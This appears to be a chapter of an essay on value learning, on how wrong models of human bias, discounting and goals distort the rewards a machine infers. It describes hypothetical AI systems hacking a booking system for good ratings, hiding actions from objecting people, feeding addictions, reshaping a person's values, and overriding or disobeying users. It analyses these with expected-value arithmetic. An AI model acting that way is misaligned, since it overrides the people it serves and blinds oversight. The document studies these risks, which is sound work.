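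If a learner's model assumes that a person can do something she can't, the learner may infer that she strongly prefers not to do it. The model can also be wrong about what counts as an action. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, software that labels the actions in a video will probably label the blow as an action, and a learner will treat it as evidence of what the pilot wants. More video won't correct the mistake, because video doesn't show the mental processes that separate a reflex from a decision.

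A learner can also infer the wrong values when it misjudges what a person knows or remembers. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes he knew this will infer that he wanted a walk. A woman who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. If a person keeps forgetting her passwords, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting will infer that she enjoys resetting them.

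Steinhardt and Evans showed how plans complicate inference by simulating a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much the finished paper is worth to her. A rational person would write it on the first day or never. After six days of delay, a learner that allows only for noise assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. An assistant that relied on this learner might stop reminding her of the deadline. When she finally does the work, the learner infers that her choices were mostly random, and its estimate of the paper's worth returns to about where it began. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

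The evidence may also be too weak to correct a mistake. Suppose a woman spends 99 days on a boring job to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she likes boring jobs predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal could do better, but if it gets two days wrong over minor details, it will score worse. Engineers who choose models by predictive accuracy would choose the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to a person's goals, although someone has to decide which those are.

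Enough data may show whether a person is working towards a goal or enjoys the work itself, because the two lead to many small differences in behaviour. But most records cover many people briefly, and the long ones have gaps. For example, a website may record a student reading her course notes every night but have no record of her taking the exam. In a note on the essay, Rohin Shah points out that this particular problem would disappear if we had a person's entire policy.

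### How far small errors spread

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct account of a person's values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. Take any assumed model and any set of observations. There is then a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like, but whose true reward function is very far from the one the learner infers. (The squared error is more than half the largest possible.)

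Imagine a dial that someone can set anywhere from 0 to 1. She sets it to 1, and the learner infers that she wants high settings. But suppose that people who want low settings have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny region around 1. If the region is small enough, they still hardly ever choose a setting there, so the model describes them almost perfectly. Yet someone who does choose 1 is far more likely to be one of them. Hong and colleagues think such cases are improbable in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with what the learner observes.

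For the encouraging result, let θ\* be the true value of the number that describes a person's rewards, and let D(θ) measure how far her behaviour is from what the model predicts for someone with rewards θ. D(θ\*) is then the error in the human model. With plenty of data, the learner settles on the value θ̃ that makes D smallest. Hong and colleagues assume that the probabilities are *strongly log-concave*, which implies that D rises at least as steeply as a certain parabola on either side of its minimum:

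D(θ\*) ≥ D(θ̃) + (c/2)(θ̃ − θ\*)².

D is never negative, so

(θ̃ − θ\*)² ≤ (2/c) D(θ\*).

If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.01, the inferred number is off by at most 0.2. This limit shrinks as the model improves, and it halves when the model's error falls to a quarter of its previous value.

The log-concavity assumption roughly means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further won't make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a small navigation problem that violates this assumption. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is often false.

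They also derived limits for particular biases, such as putting too little weight on the future, but these can be very loose. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent has five actions and rewards of up to 3. If the learner assumes that the agent multiplies a reward by 0.98 for each step of delay, but the true figure is 0.97, the formula allows D(θ\*) to be as high as 500. Since the number to infer lay between 1 and 4, a limit like this rules out nothing unless c is very large.

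The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formulas. In three grid worlds, simulated agents could take a small nearby reward or a dangerous route to a larger one. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In the video game Lunar Lander, some misjudged the power of the lander's engines and others were still learning to fly. In all cases, small errors in the learner's model of the agent led to small errors in the inferred reward.

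Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skilful play would misread where they were trying to land. As the researchers blended the players' real behaviour into the learner's model, its estimate of the landing site improved. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and the blend moved the model directly towards how the players really behaved. Researchers who don't already know how people behave can't be sure that a change to their model brings it closer to that behaviour.

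In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that ignoring agents' biases and treating them all as noisy choosers damaged the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, an agent goes to a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to find a much better one. The learner infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

### No guarantee at all

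The most pessimistic results come from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if the reward functions are exact opposites, and it ignores how large the rewards are. They then ask when a learner with a slightly wrong model can guarantee a small distance between the inferred and true rewards.

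The noisy-choice model is robust to a person's departures from it only if she behaves like a noisy chooser with slightly different rewards. The woman with a 2-unit temptation towards crisps doesn't meet this condition, because she behaves like someone who ranks crisps and fruit the other way round.

They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards can guarantee any distance below 1 if the observed behaviour is even slightly off. For example, suppose someone prefers A to B by 0.001 units. With β = 1, the noisy-choice formula predicts that she picks A 50.025 percent of the time. If she has the opposite preference, it predicts 49.975 percent, so a tiny error in the observations is enough to make one preference look like the other. If her preference really is that weak, the mistake matters little. But a record this close to even could also come from someone who cares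 a great deal and chooses very unreliably, and then the mistake would be serious.

The results about discounting are more surprising. Suppose a woman multiplies each later day's reward by 0.90, but the learner's model uses 0.89. A reward function might give 89 for entering a room and take away 100 for leaving it the next day. At the learner's rate these two terms cancel (0.89 × 100 = 89), so its model predicts the same behaviour with or without them, and the learner may include them in the reward function it infers. At the woman's real rate, entering the room is worth 89 − 90 = −1. If both terms are a thousand times larger, they still cancel at the learner's rate, but at hers entering the room is worth −1,000, which could outweigh everything she cares about.

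We can choose a multiple large enough to do this however close the two rates are. Skalse and Abate prove that the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. But a mistake about β doesn't harm the ranking of policies.

| What the model gets slightly wrong | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
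|---|---|---|
| How reliably the person chooses (β) | Not treated separately | Ranking of policies survives |
| How she discounts the future | Limited error, if log-concavity and a unique best fit hold | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| How actions lead to outcomes | Limited error, under the same conditions | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| Her behaviour in general | Limited error under the same conditions, otherwise possibly very large | No guarantee below 1 |

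The two papers consider different sets of reward functions, which is why they seem to contradict each other about discounting. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the learner was given everything about the rewards except one number, so it could not add a strange feature to a room. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. They agree that restricting the candidates to a set that still includes the true reward function might avoid some of their results. They also object to measuring error by the distance between numbers, because a reward function with very small values is numerically close to its opposite.

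I think the favourable results are a reasonable guide to tasks like landing a spacecraft, where an engineer can list in advance what the person might want. They are a much less reliable guide to learning a person's values in general, because nobody has such a list. The pessimistic results show that a learner can't rule out a terrible mistake. They don't show that such mistakes are common, and neither paper measures how often they would occur with real people.

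### Mistaking means for ends

Even a small error in the rewards a machine learns can also lead to very bad results. Suppose a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, a helpful machine should cook them more often. If she prefers ice cream but chose the vegetables for her health, the machine should look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that common methods for learning rewards confuse these two reasons for choosing. People prefer situations that are likely to lead to something good later, and the methods then treat those situations as good in themselves.

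They illustrate this with a world that has three states: waiting, a stepping stone and a goal. Suppose that someone who tries to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in a hundred, which takes her to the stepping stone. She can stay there or move on to the goal, after which she is back to waiting. Waiting is worth 0, each moment on the stepping stone costs 1, and the goal is worth 100. Now suppose the learner gets everything right except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, because people always seem pleased to reach it. The average rewards per step are

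| What the machine does | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays on the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

The machine stays on the stepping stone, which is the worst thing it could do. Marklund and colleagues prove that even the slightest confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb past a ladder to reach a key. An agent that learned its rewards from people in a 2018 experiment climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Patients start treatment by trying to hold off for a minute, then for longer. If the AI learned to value those first short delays, it might repeat them forever, since a cured patient would bring it no more reward.

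Their proof covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of the confusion is too strict to fit most real cases. The video game suggests that the problem also occurs outside the mathematics, but the engineers easily noticed the agent on the ladder. Engineers might be slower to notice a therapist whose patients seemed to make a little progress every week.

### Why capable machines make the problem worse

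Dragan (2024), in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes how such mistakes could become dangerous. Suppose you ask a machine to book a table at a full restaurant, and it breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with yours. You see the reservation and give the machine a good rating, which you would not have done if you had known how it got the table. Someone with an addiction may rate answers that feed it above answers that help him quit, even if he wants to quit, and the machine then learns to feed the addiction.

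Dragan agrees with the objection that a machine clever enough to do harm would probably know that nobody wants it. She still worries, because engineers train the machine to pursue the learned rewards, and knowing what people want doesn't change those rewards. She considers it promising to ask the machine what people want and train it on the answer instead. But when she asked a language model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy, it refused when it had to explain its answer and agreed when it had to answer only yes or no.

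In 2024 she thought the damage was still small because machines could not yet pursue a goal competently in situations very different from their training. This protection weakens as machines improve. A machine that can predict people would object also has a reason to hide what it is doing, and if it does, people can no longer supply the evidence that would correct it.

### Whether to override a habit

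Because a learner may be wrong, it has to consider what a mistake would cost. Suppose a machine is 90 percent sure that a habit is a fault. Overriding the habit gains the person 1 if the machine is right and costs her 20 if it is wrong. The expected value is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

Leaving the habit alone is worth 0, while overriding it has a negative expected value, so the machine should leave it alone even though it assigns a high probability to the habit being a fault. Overriding would make sense only if that probability were above 20/21, or about 95.2 percent.

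The machine may do better by asking the person. If her answer settles whether the habit is a fault, the machine can override the habit when it is one and otherwise do nothing. The expected value of asking is then 0.9 minus the value lost by bothering her, so the machine should ask whenever that loss is below 0.9.

Now suppose an engineer programs the machine to be certain that this habit is a fault. The machine expects to gain 1 unit by overriding the habit. It never asks the person first, because asking would take time and couldn't change its estimate. If the right level of confidence was 90 percent, then among 100 people with the habit, the machine will help 90 by 1 unit each and harm the other 10 by a total of 200 units. Their complaints won't correct the error, because Bayes' rule can't move a probability away from 100 percent.

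A person's answer is less useful if the fault affects it. Suppose that half of the people with the fault defend the habit, as the woman with anorexia might, and that everyone who values the habit defends it. In 45 percent of cases, the person disowns the habit and the machine can safely override it. When someone defends it, the chance of a fault falls only to about 82 percent, which is not high enough to justify overriding. Asking is now worth 0.45 minus the burden of asking.

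### Overriding and obedience

In an appendix to their paper on planners and rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann try to define when a machine overrides what someone wants. For example, a company shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. Drugs or forced brain surgery could change people's behaviour much more thoroughly than advertisements could.

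Suppose a machine can either leave a woman alone or change her so that she pursues a new reward function of its choosing. If it changes her, two accounts fit everything she does afterward. The first is that she is rational throughout and now has new values. The second is that her values haven't changed, but the machine has broken the link between them and her actions. The second account is what we mean by overriding. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where her own policy leads to a high loss under her reward function.

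The definition is useful only if the machine has the right reward function. The definition also has no natural starting point. If the machine doesn't make the woman perfectly rational, her policy may still have a high loss, so leaving her as she is also counts as overriding her. By this standard, Martin's machine would classify letting him eat plain food as overriding him. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't capture ideas like self-determination.

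They also show why a machine might want to override people. Suppose that a woman left alone gets a total reward of 10. The machine could change her so that she wants something very easy to provide, which would be worth 500 if it counted as her real reward. By her original values, her new life would be worth 8. If the machine gives just a 1 percent chance to the account on which her new values are real, changing her has an expected value of

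0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8 = 12.92,

so it changes her. Keeping some doubt about what a person values does not protect her here, since the machine can choose which doubtful possibility to make attractive. And if she is less than fully rational, the machine can gain by taking over even when it is certain of her values, because it can pursue them better than she does.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in *Should robots be obedient?* (2017) that a robot that best served people's preferences would not blindly obey an irrational person. They also argued that a robot with a wrong model of what people want can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that disobeyed an irrational person would also take control away from that person.

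The two points fit together if we ask how much the machine trusts its own model. Suppose a woman's orders serve her values 80 percent of the time. The machine's judgement does so 90 percent of the time if its model of her is right, and 40 percent of the time if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the model is right, the machine should disobey only when

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) > 0.8,

which means p > 0.8. A machine that takes its model for granted sets p to 1 and disobeys whenever the two disagree. Her repeated objections are the best sign that p is lower, but such a machine explains them as further errors of hers.

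### Remedies and their costs

An obvious remedy is to let the learner use several error models. Suppose it gives equal weight to two explanations of why she chooses crisps: she prefers crisps by 1.39 units, or she prefers fruit by 0.61 units but temptation hides it. On average crisps lead by 0.39 units, so the learner buys crisps. It would buy fruit if the temptation explanation had more than about 69 percent of the weight. Watching more evenings would not change the weights the engineer set. But the weights at least represent the learner's uncertainty, which gives it a reason to check what she orders in the morning or to ask her.

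People still have to supply the explanations that a learner considers. A learner with models of ten kinds of temptation will misread the man at the closed café if none of them allows for his not knowing the opening hours. Dragan recommends that a machine keep track of all the possibilities for its rewards instead of settling on one best guess. This helps when the training data leave something open, such as whether a lot of persuasion is good when a little was. She warns that it does not correct systematic bias in people's feedback, which makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer as it gets more data.

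Answering a machine's questions takes time and attention, and people may stop reading them. Their answers also depend on how the question is asked, as the experiments on rules of choice showed. Dragan wants machines to seek oversight for consequential decisions, which limits the number of questions. But a machine can't recognise which decisions are consequential without some idea of what the person cares about, and Martin's machine might treat a decision about pudding as trivial.

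Engineers could also confine a learner to narrow tasks, where its candidates can cover nearly everything a person might want. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hold that no realistic model of behaviour is free of misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains. A machine that only picks the cheapest energy tariff can do a lot of good with little risk, but it can't help with most of the decisions people find hard. A narrow task can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it, for instance when an assistant that compares grocery prices starts to suggest meals.

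A machine that only imitates a person can't discard one of her values by mistake, but as Christiano noted, it can't improve on her choices either. Imitation also works only when the machine's situation resembles the person's. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a software agent would never perform most of the actions in books and videos, and that it is hard to improve a self-driving car by studying how people drove in the 1930s.

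*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, suggests aligning machines with standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of with preferences. A shopping assistant's standard might be to buy what the customer asks for and respect any standing instruction she gave when calm. The assistant could then stop Nora's biscuits and buy Martin his plain food without judging whose habit was a fault. Like Sugden's proposal to give people opportunities, this replaces a question about someone's mind with one about which arrangements people would accept.

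Agreed standards shift part of the problem to the people who write them, who have to decide whether Nora's morning instruction outranks her evening one. This is the same dispute as the one about Joe at the mirror. They can settle it openly and change the decision later, which is an advantage over a hidden line in an error model. But a majority may agree on a standard that suits most people and treats someone like Martin as ill. In a new situation, there may be no agreed standard.

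### The harm of leaving errors alone

Leaving an error uncorrected can also do harm, so these difficulties don't mean that machines should never correct anyone. In the habit example, leaving the habit alone was the best choice available without asking, yet 90 people in 100 kept a fault they would have been better off without. A machine that follows in-the-moment ratings and feeds someone's addiction isn't neutral, because it relies on the assumption that his choices show what he wants.

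The arithmetic can also favour acting. Suppose that correcting an error gains 20 if the machine is right and costs 1 if it is wrong. Even if it is only 10 percent sure that the behaviour is an error, the expected value of correcting it is

0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1.

Americans in Britain sometimes look left before stepping into the road, when the nearest cars come from the right. Someone who pulls one of them back may occasionally grab a person who had seen the car and had time to cross. She will be annoyed, but she can explain the mistake at once and cross a moment later. If she had not seen the car, she could have been killed while the other person stopped to ask.
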